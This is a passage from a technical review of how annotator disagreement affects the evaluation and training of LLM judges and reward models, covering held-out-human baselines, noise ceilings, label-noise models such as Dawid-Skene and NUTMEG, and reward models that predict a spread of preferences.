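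HPSv2.1 still falls about 6 points short of the fairer figure, even though the models faced a five-vote majority, a slightly steadier target than four votes. A small network that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, about as good as a designer. The older reward models had learned mainly from photo-style images, so much of their weakness probably came from the wrong training data. Most of the gap between 61% and 100% reflects how little the designers agree.

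### Giving people and models the same target

Most comparisons with a held-out human involve LLM judges. The pitfalls in those studies apply equally to reward models, because they come from how researchers build and select the labels. The gaps may differ in size, though, because a reward model is trained on its annotators' choices and a judge usually is not.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) develops the most careful version of the test, Consensus-Sensitive Judge Evaluation, and applies it to three sets of software ratings: 1,163 summaries of computer code with three raters each, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing changes to their code) with six raters each, and 124 pieces of Java code graded for readability by nine students.

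The method first sorts items into groups with high, partial and low agreement among raters. For commit messages, agreement was high if all six raters gave the same grade, partial if their grades spanned one point, and low if they spanned two or more. Between 45% and 50% of the messages had low agreement, depending on the criterion.

The next step is to compare people with the model. Earlier studies often used what He and colleagues call the raw gap:

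raw gap = α(humans with one another) − α(model with the panel's median grade).

A negative value appears to favour the model. The comparison is unfair because the median smooths out individual quirks, which makes it an easier target than another person's grade. The matched gap gives the human a similar target:

matched gap = α(each human with the median of the others) − α(model with the panel's median grade).

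On the readability ratings, a held-out student agreed more closely with the median of the other eight (alpha 0.40) than the judge, Mistral Large, did with the human median (0.28). The judge seemed slightly better than people when its alpha was compared with the humans' alpha with one another, which was 0.23.

The table gives each alpha over all items. The original judge is the one that did best in the earlier study of each dataset: GPT-4-turbo for code summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

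| Ratings | Held-out human | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary covers the code, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Summary covers the code, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Summary is concise, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Summary is concise, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Summary is fluent, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Summary is fluent, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
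| Message says what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Message says why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Code is readable | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The held-out human is ahead in every row, though only narrowly on whether a message says why, and Mistral Large's shortfall on readability isn't statistically significant. Disagreement among the raters therefore doesn't account for most of these models' low scores. The newer models are much better at programming than the original judges, but overall they are no closer to the raters. He and colleagues reused the original studies' prompts word for word, and different instructions might have helped the newer models. On conciseness, for example, a capable model could apply a different standard from the raters'.

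One system, CodeVisionary, in which several AI agents negotiate a grade, scored 0.52 on readability, higher than the 0.40 for a held-out student. A system can do better than a student because a student's grade contains personal quirks that a good prediction of the panel's median can avoid.

### How selection makes a model look superhuman

On contested items, comparing a model's agreement with the human median to humans' agreement with one another can exaggerate the model's lead, because the median is easier to match. On messages with low agreement about why a change was made, the humans' alpha with one another was 0.40, while GPT-4's alpha with the median was 0.63. A held-out human's alpha with the median was 0.57, so most of GPT-4's apparent lead came from the easier target. The remaining difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant.

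Matching the targets is not always enough, because the researchers chose the contested items using the same ratings that they then used to score the humans. Suppose four raters each pick the better answer 80% of the time, with independent errors, and a researcher keeps only the pairs on which the first three split two to one. On these pairs, a held-out member of the trio matches the other two a third of the time, counting a tie as half. The selection guarantees this figure, however skilled the raters are. The fourth rater matches the trio's majority 68% of the time, and so seems about twice as good as the others, only because the fourth rater's vote wasn't used to choose the pairs.

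An LLM judge is in the same position as the fourth rater. On code summaries to which all three raters gave different grades for coverage, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median was 0.45 in Java and 0.41 in Python, compared with 0.02 and −0.02 for a held-out human. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the judge is far better than people on the items that people find hardest.

He and colleagues used two controls to check such results. One, the constant-quality null, replaces the judge with a human. They held out each rater in turn, used only the remaining raters to decide which items were contested, and scored the held-out rater as if that person were the model. On the coverage ratings, this human "judge" also appeared to beat humans, by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries, against the same two raters, was 0.26 and 0.30. Selection alone can therefore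 produce a lead at least as large as the model's, and if anything the model did worse than the held-out human.

The other control, the split panel, needs at least six raters. Three of them decide which items are contested, and the other three provide the labels and the held-out human. He and colleagues averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first three. On the contested commit messages, GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03 in judging whether a message gives the reason for the change.

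Selecting items with high agreement also inflates human scores. If all six raters gave a message the same grade, each one matches the others perfectly by construction. When high-agreement messages were selected using only the other five raters' grades, the held-out human's alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what changed and to 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse. On readability, a similar check reduced Mistral Large's shortfall on high-agreement code from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant. Testing a reward model separately on agreed and contested pairs raises both problems, and most preference datasets have too few votes per pair to keep the held-out rater out of the selection.

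Human-Ceiling Agreement, proposed by He and colleagues, ranks judges with a single number. It measures how much closer a judge's grades are to individual ratings than random grades would be, on a scale where 0 is the random level and 1 is the human level. Each item is weighted by how much closer humans are to one another than random grades are to them, or by zero if they are no closer. The messages contested on why make up half of the items but only 17% of the weight. This weighting is sensible for comparing judges, since contested items provide little evidence about which judge is better. A developer worried about moral and political prompts would need a separate measure, because this one gives very little weight to the prompts that divide people most.

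### Where human agreement is lower

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges fall further behind people on subjective criteria. Three people and five LLM judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, each graded 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages about health, finance and everyday life. One criterion, task quality, covered requirements that a grader could check. The researchers classed the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up content), as subjective. The table gives average correlations between pairs of graders.

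| Criterion | Two humans | A judge and a human | Judge–human as a share of human–human | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% | 0.530 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% | 0.356 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% | 0.349 |

Judges' correlation with humans falls by 0.211 between task quality and linguistic acceptability. These figures suggest that about half of that fall comes from disagreement among the humans and half from the judges' own shortcomings. Human agreement also falls between the two criteria, and if the judges had still reached 88% of it, as they did on task quality, their correlation would have fallen by 0.103, to about 0.315. The same calculation for hallucinations gives a similar split. Both estimates assume that a judge of constant quality would reach the same share of human agreement on every criterion, which is plausible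 but unproven.

The result is only indirect evidence about value-laden prompts. Whether an answer contains made-up content is partly a factual question, and neither subjective criterion concerns morals or politics. Only one criterion was checkable, so the contrast may reflect something particular about task quality. The gap between judges' agreement with one another and their agreement with humans ranged from 0.005 in Telugu to 0.227 in Bengali.

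The choice of target also matters. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that comparing the judges with the average of three humans raises their task-quality correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two humans. When they instead compared both a judge and a held-out human with the average of the other two people, the human did better on all three criteria. They couldn't run this check on a second dataset, about community health, because the labels from its 15 annotators were merged without a record of who gave which. Judges' correlation with those labels averaged only 0.093, but without a human reference we can't tell whether a person would have done better.

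On the subjective criteria, two judges agreed with each other about as well as two humans did, but both agreed much less with the humans. The judges' agreement must come partly from tendencies that the humans don't share, and averaging the judges doesn't remove these. On linguistic acceptability, the average of all five judges had a correlation of about 0.38 with the two-person target, compared with 0.43 for one held-out human. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach about 0.40. On task quality, however, the average of two judges was enough to exceed the human's correlation. Averaging several reward models should be limited in the same way as averaging judges if the models have all learned the same shortcut.

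A judge's low correlation with human grades is easier to interpret when people hardly disagree with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people graded 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two of them was 0.967. Two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, reached correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human grade. The judges were consistent, giving identical scores to 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers when the grading was repeated three times. Since the human labels were not noisy, the low correlations must come from the judges.

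The low correlations don't show how current judges perform. Both judges are old and small, and the answers came from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that often writes obviously bad answers. The judges did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.592 and 0.678, and poorly on writing, with 0.156 and 0.132. Both also did poorly on reasoning, and each category had only 60 answers, so the low writing scores are weak evidence of a particular weakness on matters of taste.

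### The choice of humans

A held-out human is a fair reference only for the panel they belong to. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had graded the same 1,600 news summaries. The panels, three experts and five crowdworkers, had the same instructions and the same four criteria, such as coherence and relevance. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average grades, depending on the criterion, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

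The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since the correlation between one crowdworker and the average of the other four was between 0.61 and 0.63. On coherence, the reliability of the crowd's average was 0.83, slightly above the experts' 0.79. The judge fails the held-out test badly against the crowd, but the experts fail it just as badly, since their average grades had a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.07 with the crowd's. A more capable judge did no better against the crowd. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

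The two panels seem to have measured different things. Differences between the 16 summarising systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' grades but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's. The crowd's grades depended more on which article was summarised. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause or claim that either panel was right.

If a model does worse than a held-out human, disagreement within the panel therefore can't explain the gap. But this doesn't prove that the model is incapable, because it may be applying a different standard, as the experts were. Conversely, a reward model trained on a company's contractors could match a held-out contractor and still predict the wider public's preferences poorly, even if the contractors' labels were reliable.

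The held-out expert baseline is probably too high. The experts graded in two rounds and could see one another's first grades in the second. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71. In the final data, a held-out expert's correlation with the other two averages 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the judge. Some of that difference may come from experts moving towards their colleagues' grades, which the judge never saw.

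### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

*Underperformance or Pluralism* (Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi) points out that, on opinions and moral questions, standard measures can only compare a model with an average gold standard. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed comparing the model with each person's settled view instead, which required a way to remove the labels that people would not stand by.

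They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they could judge the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. Let f be the chance that a label differs from the primary one. In a task with two possible labels, an annotator who answers twice gives contradictory answers if exactly one of them is a slip. The expected share of contradictions, r, is therefore

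r = 2f(1 − f), so f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

If a share p of the observed labels favour A, the estimated share of people whose primary label is A is

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f).

In the three-day retest of preferences about personalised answers, people repeated 68% of their choices, which gives an f of 0.2 if there were no ties. An observed 60–40 split would then correspond to a split of about 67–33 in settled views, and an observed 80–20 split to complete agreement. If people have no settled view and choose at random, f is 0.5 and the formula divides by zero, which is appropriate because there are no primary labels to recover.

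Few datasets have enough repeated questions to estimate f for every person and item, so Gordon and colleagues pooled items with similar levels of disagreement. They then calculated the score of an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label. Real classifiers reach an ROC AUC of 0.95 against the majority labels on a popular task of detecting toxic comments. (ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.) Even the imaginary classifier reaches only 0.73 against individuals' estimated primary labels. The correction made little difference on classic tasks such as recognising objects in images.

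The fall from 0.95 to 0.73 doesn't mean that the real classifiers are poor. The imaginary classifier makes no errors against the majority, so it falls short only because some people's settled views differ from the majority's. The correction depends on the estimate of f, though. For toxic comments, repeated questions gave an average of 0.12, while a method that predicts each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators gave 0.16 or 0.22, depending on which data the researchers used to measure its errors. The formula also assumes that slips are random, so an annotator who always favours longer answers would count as having a settled view.

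Even without slips, averaging the most popular label's share of the votes overestimates the ceiling when each pair has only a few votes. On 60–40 pairs, panels of three are unanimous 28% of the time and otherwise split two to one, so the average share is 0.28 + 0.72 × 2/3 = 76%, while the true ceiling is 60%. A researcher who relied on the 76% would attribute 16 points of error to a perfect model. The designers' figure of 74.1% is too high for the same reason.

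Estimators that correct for small samples can overcorrect. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) compared several estimators on GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 annotators each. With the labels grouped into seven classes, the simple method put the unavoidable error at 25.8%, and an estimator designed for small samples put it at 39.1%. A representative classifier had an error of 38.8%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement by the first estimate and none by the second.

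Inoshita also corrected for annotators' slips, based on work by Gordon and colleagues, and split each comment's annotators into two groups. Inoshita used one group's labels to estimate the ceiling and the other's to score the classifier, so that chance features of the same votes couldn't affect both. The unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator and the correction. A share above 100% is impossible, so either the estimated ceiling is too low or the labels have leaked between training and testing. After varying the settings further, Inoshita concluded only that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable.

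The uncertainty was smaller, but still large, on a dataset about offensive language with five annotators per item. A public classifier was wrong 33.2% of the time, and an estimated 41% to 64% of that error was due to disagreement. Its developers hadn't trained it on that dataset. A classifier trained for the task would probably make fewer avoidable errors, so disagreement would account for a larger share of its error.

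## Statistical models that separate disagreement from error

A noise ceiling describes a whole dataset, but to repair the labels or the reward model, a developer also needs to know which labels are mistakes and which pairs people really disagree about. Some statistical models estimate this from annotators' voting records, and others represent the disagreement in the reward model's output. They all rely on assumptions about what disagreement looks like, which largely determine what counts as an error.

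### Dawid and Skene's single true label

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the error rates of several observers who judge the same cases. Their model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody sees, and that each annotator reports it with a personal error rate. As *From Ground Truth to Measurement* explains, it estimates the true labels and the annotators' reliability together. If there are two labels, equally common and equally easy to recognise, the procedure is:

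1. Take the majority label on each item as the provisional truth.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy, a, as the share of their labels that match it.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving each vote a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the numbers settle.

Suppose three annotators have estimated accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%. The first picks answer A and the other two pick B. The vote for A has a weight of 2.20 and the two votes for B have a combined weight of 1.69, so the model gives A a 62% chance of being the true label. This improves on majority voting for questions like the triangle one, where one careful annotator may be right and two careless ones wrong.

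Suppose 80% of annotators belong to one moral camp and 20% to another. The camps agree on 70% of the pairs and choose opposite answers on the rest, and nobody makes a mistake. Given enough labels, the model will treat the larger camp's answers as correct and estimate an accuracy of about 100% for its members and 70% for the others. An annotator from the larger camp who clicks at random on 60% of the pairs would get the same 70% estimate. The low estimate reduces the weight of the smaller camp's votes on every pair, including those that have nothing to do with morals. If the camps were the same size, the model would fit the votes equally well whichever camp it treated as correct.

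The model fails here because it assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Careless annotators err on different pairs, while those in the smaller camp disagree with the majority on the same ones. The votes contain this difference, but the model cannot represent it.

Researchers still apply the approach to preference data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a hidden true preference for each comparison and the reliability of each annotator, then weights the training data by those reliability estimates. The paper presents this as a remedy for disagreement "especially for controversial or subjective topics", but the assumption of one true preference is least plausible on those topics.

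When each pair has only one label, the only check on the annotator is the model being trained. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives full weight to every comparison whose label matches the model's prediction and adjusts only the others. When the researchers deliberately reversed 10% to 30% of the labels, a language model trained this way did better than one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. But they also prove that the method can find reversed labels only on pairs with large enough score gaps, and that the same limit applies to any method with one label per comparison.

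Suppose 20% of labels are reversed at random. If 95% of annotators prefer one answer, a label for the other answer has an 83% chance of being a reversal. If the split is 60–40, the chance is only 27%. Most labels for the less popular answer then come from people who prefer it, so correcting those labels would remove more opinions than errors.

### A true label for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) relaxes the assumption that each item has a single true label by giving each group of annotators its own. On each item, annotator j reports their group's true label with probability θ_j. Otherwise they "spam", and their label comes from a personal habit such as always clicking A. The method estimates every θ_j and every group's label from the votes. When a group's members differ from everyone else on the same items, the method can attribute the difference to a different group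 label, whereas differences on scattered items lower the members' θ_j.

To test this, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups' true labels differed and how often annotators spammed. Dawid and Skene's model recovered the majority's labels well, but as the groups diverged, it and four other standard methods got worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model that assumes each item has a single true label.

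The simulated annotators behaved almost exactly as NUTMEG assumes, so this was a favourable test. Even so, NUTMEG overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely differed and underestimated it when they nearly always did. It also needs many labels per item when a group is small. When the groups differed on 20% of items, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on a minority that made up 30% of annotators, compared with 80% from giving the minority the majority's answer. The same accuracy for a 10% minority would have required more than 15 labels per item. Much of the difficulty is that many items have no labels from the small group. If annotators are drawn at random, five labels will include none from a 20% minority on about 33% of items.

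NUTMEG also requires each annotator's group as an input. In a test on real ratings, Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by demographics. Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than classifiers trained on majority votes or on all the raw labels. For offensiveness, which is closer to a moral judgment, the difference was not significant. Ivey and colleagues read the comments and found most of them highly subjective, so annotators probably disagreed, but not along demographic lines.

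In a case like that, NUTMEG treats a sincere dissenter within a group the same as a careless annotator, because "spam" covers any departure from the group's label. If a whole group makes the same mistake, NUTMEG accepts it as that group's true label. If the annotators in the vitamin D example had been grouped by medical training, the wrong answer would have counted as the laypeople's valid view. Researchers could instead group annotators by how they vote, but Ivey and colleagues did not test this.

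### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to distinguish errors from valid variation by going back to the annotators. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labelled 500 sentence pairs. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it.

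Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if no annotator who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. In one item, the first sentence says a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second says preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation, so the label is an error. But two of the other three annotators accepted that explanation, so a definition based on peers' judgments would have kept the label.

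The self-judgment rule marked 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) as errors. Removing explanations that their own writers rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only those that most peers accepted raised it to 0.69. The second increase is partly automatic, since peers tend to reject labels they disagree with. Some disagreement remained even then, with an average of 1.28 different labels per item.

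The data also show that many rare labels are not errors. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors. At least one of the annotators who chose them still stood by each of the other 58. GPT-4, which could read the explanations, found 46 errors in its top 100, and the best ranking based on peers' judgments found 47.

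A second look also has weaknesses. An annotator may give up a reasonable label after reading a colleague's argument, and a misconception that someone still holds a month later will be counted as valid variation. The procedure also takes about 20 minutes of annotators' time per item.

Several projects have since used the data. *EVADE* (2025) has language models generate and check the explanations, to find errors without a second round of human work. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses the explanations to imitate individual annotators' reasoning rather than to find errors. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the four annotators differed in how often they used each label and how they wrote their explanations. It found stronger differences of the same kind in ratings of paraphrases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* fitted its error model to the data and found evidence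 of difficult items, stable differences between annotators and momentary lapses in the same 500 items.

All four projects concern inference or paraphrase, not preference pairs. On the question about physically disciplining a pet, the method would probably identify an annotator who had misread one of the answers. It might work less well when the two answers are similar, because many of Wu's participants defended a choice they had never made. Someone with no settled preference could easily accept their own explanation a month later.

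### What standard reward models learn from a split vote

Developers can also leave the votes as they are and train the reward model to represent them. Zhang and colleagues first tested whether ordinary reward models already do this. They trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's label as a separate example. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the answer it preferred on held-out pairs.

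| Annotators' votes | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
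| All pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |

The reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, the models were most confident on pairs where annotators had strong and opposite preferences. Training on all the labels lowered confidence on every kind of pair but did little to separate disputed pairs from agreed ones.

The lower confidence was still an improvement. The MultiPref model trained on majority labels agreed with individual annotators' labels 66.3% of the time, about 10 points less than its average confidence. The one trained on all labels agreed 64.8% of the time, almost equal to its average confidence of 64.7%. It had learned roughly how often people agree overall, but not which pairs they disagree on. Its confidence was therefore as misleading on agreed pairs as on diverging ones, since 66.9% is very low for a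 pair on which nobody dissented.

The LLM judge that Zhang and colleagues tested behaved similarly on MultiPref. It picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models that output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The model treats an annotator's score for an answer as a draw from a normal distribution with these values. The difference between the scores of answers A and B is then also normal, with

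mean d = μ_A − μ_B and variance s² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar answers alike. During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ in proportion to the share of annotators who declared a tie.

Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything above 1.5 is a significant preference for A, with the same cut-offs in reverse for B. The predicted share of each label is the area under the normal curve between its cut-offs:

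p_k = Φ((b_k − d) / s) − Φ((b_(k−1) − d) / s),

where b_(k−1) and b_k are the lower and upper cut-offs for label k. If q_k is the share of annotators who actually gave label k, the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

L = Σ q_k ln(q_k / p_k).

Suppose all four annotators call one pair a tie, while on another pair two significantly prefer A and two significantly prefer B. The ideal Bradley-Terry gap is 0 for both pairs. In the new model, the mean d is also 0 for both, but the standard deviation s differs. A small s suits the first pair. With s = 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of people will declare a tie. A large s suits the second. With s = 3, the model predicts 13% ties and 31% significantly preferring each response. So s measures how much people's judgments differ, which a single score gap can't show.

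The table gives each model's accuracy against individual labels and how well it detects pairs with significantly diverging preferences. The detection measure is again ROC AUC (AUROC), on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. For standard models, Zhang and colleagues treated a smaller score gap as a sign of disagreement. For mean-and-variance models, they used the gap between the means, reduced in proportion to the spreads.

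| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained only on who won | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
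| Predicted shares of grades 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, the new loss raised detection by 0.16 over the model trained on majority labels, without reducing accuracy. On HelpSteer2, the gain was 0.10.

The baseline makes the MultiPref gain look larger than it is. A detection score below 0.5 means that disagreement went with larger score gaps rather than smaller ones. If larger gaps are instead taken to predict disagreement, the standard models reach 0.54 and 0.56 on MultiPref. Nemotron, a public reward model with 70 billion parameters, goes from 0.400 to 0.600 on the same test, which nearly matches the new method. Contested pairs may often contain a conspicuous difference, such as a refusal beside a full answer, that causes both a large score gap and disagreement. Reversing the prediction makes almost no difference on HelpSteer2, where the gain from modelling the spread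 is more convincing.

A score of 0.615 is also too low to identify individual contested pairs reliably, though it can help select pairs for people to check. Zhang and colleagues used their model of grades to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. They read these prompts and found that 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and that the judge preferred the complying answer in all 21.

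The variance doesn't show why annotators differ. On the pet question, σ will be large whether they hold opposing views or have no view and click at random, and one judgment per person isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

A normal curve can't represent two camps of raters, because its single peak falls between them. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows distributions with several peaks and tests them on the individual HelpSteer2 labels. The model predicted multiple peaks more often when raters disagreed more strongly.

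Predicting how much raters will disagree is difficult even for ordinary ratings. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), predicted variances correlated with the variances of human ratings at about 0.3 to 0.45 on three datasets. The models ranked items in roughly the right order, but their predictions clustered in the middle, so they overestimated disagreement on unanimous items and underestimated it on divided ones.

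### Fixing the scale of the spread

Records of who won can't determine the scale of the means and spreads. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs supply a scale, provided annotators mean the same thing by "slightly better". *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* instead adds two labels to single answers, for example whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If these correspond to thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores of the shares of people who place the answer above each, then

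s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁,

where r is the answer's mean and s its standard deviation.

With thresholds at 0 and 2, if 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is 2 and the spread is 2. If 98% find it acceptable and 50% good, the mean is still 2 but the spread is only about 1. The two extra labels are therefore enough to distinguish an answer that divides people from one that doesn't.

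In the experiments, however, the extra labels came from other reward models and LLM judges. The researchers applied two thresholds to a single machine-generated score for each answer. These labels contain no information about how much people differ, so the fitted spread may partly measure how hard it is to predict another model's score. The method improved reward modelling on all four datasets of divided preferences, but measuring human disagreement on this scale would require several people to grade each answer.

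### Ensembles and what they assume

An ensemble measures a different uncertainty, the model's ignorance of the right score. Developers train K reward models with different random seeds, and sometimes on different samples of the data, and calculate the average score and its spread:

r̄ = (1 / K) Σ r_k and u = √[ Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ].

Training K full models takes a lot of compute, so many projects train only K small final layers on one shared, frozen base model. *RewardUQ* compared this design with three others: ensembles of small adapters inside the base model, repeated predictions with parts of the network switched off at random, and a Bayesian version of the final layer. No method was best in every case. Methods with a frozen base did much better when the base had already been trained as a reward model.

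All four methods produce a range of plausible scores, r̄ ± βu, where β sets the width. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, and a well-trained ensemble scores it 0.41 and the other answer 0, with βu = 0.1 for each. The plausible gap then runs from 0.21 to 0.61, which means 55% to 65% of people are predicted to prefer A, so the ensemble predicts with near certainty that people are divided.

*RewardUQ* assumes that every disagreement works like this. Under that assumption, the randomness in the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for all disagreement, and any remaining uncertainty about the scores comes from a lack of knowledge.

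The assumption fails when no set of scores can reproduce people's choices. In the earlier example with three answers and five annotators, 60% prefer A to B, but Bradley-Terry training scores B higher. With enough data, every member of an ensemble would learn the same scores, so the spread between members would shrink towards zero even though most annotators disagree with how they rank A and B.

*RewardUQ* also describes an alternative from some other work in which the scores themselves vary at random. This extra noise pulls the predicted shares towards 50%. A 60–40 split could then come from a score gap of 0.41 with no extra noise or a gap of 1 with noise that has a standard deviation of about 3.6, and the votes on that pair aren't enough to tell which.

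The evaluation in *RewardUQ* can also penalise a model that correctly predicts how a divided public would split. It counts a prediction as confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two answers don't overlap, as in the 60–40 example, and its ranking score deducts points when a confident prediction contradicts the label. With the paper's settings, a perfect model that is confident about every pair would score 0.78 on pairs with a 95% majority but only 0.11 on 60–40 pairs. A model that was never confident would score 0. The penalty matters less on RewardBench, where many items have a correct answer, than it would on moral or political prompts.

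Ensemble members that share a base model are also more likely to share an error, which won't show up in the spread of their predictions. If the base model favors "freedom" over "love", small final layers trained on the same labels will probably all favor it too, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are right.

### Separating a judge's ignorance from a panel's disagreement

Lail tries to measure ignorance and disagreement at once for an LLM judge. The judge predicts how a pool of annotators would divide between the possible labels. A regression then estimates how far to trust the prediction, expressed as the number of human labels it is worth. If the judge predicts shares q, its trust is λ, and people have already given c labels of each type, the estimate of the true shares is a Dirichlet distribution (a probability distribution over sets of shares) with parameters

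α = λq + c.

Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two items, and its prediction counts as much as four labels. The first item has no human labels, so α = (2, 2). The second has 96 labels that divide evenly, so α = (50, 50). The predicted vote is 50–50 for both, and the total uncertainty about the next label, measured as entropy, is 1 bit, so ranking items by total uncertainty can't distinguish them. On the first item, 0.16 bits of this is ignorance that more labels would reduce. On the second, ignorance accounts for less than 0.01 bits, and almost all the uncertainty is disagreement.

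To test the method against known values, Lail had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions that ranged from uninformative to nearly complete. Each die's bias represented the division of opinion. The disagreement estimate had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the dice's true randomness and −0.12 with the judge's error, while the ignorance estimate had correlations of 0.08 and 0.66, so each estimate tracked what it was meant to measure. However, the regression's inputs included how informative each description was, and developers will rarely have such direct evidence of a judge's ignorance.

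The judge's stated confidence was useless for this purpose. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the judge had no information about a die, but 15 when the judge had nearly complete information and its predictions were almost perfect.

Lail then used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. Given between 0 and 10 labels per item, the method chose the 10% of items that most needed another label. Lail measured how much the new labels reduced the error in the estimated shares.

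| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

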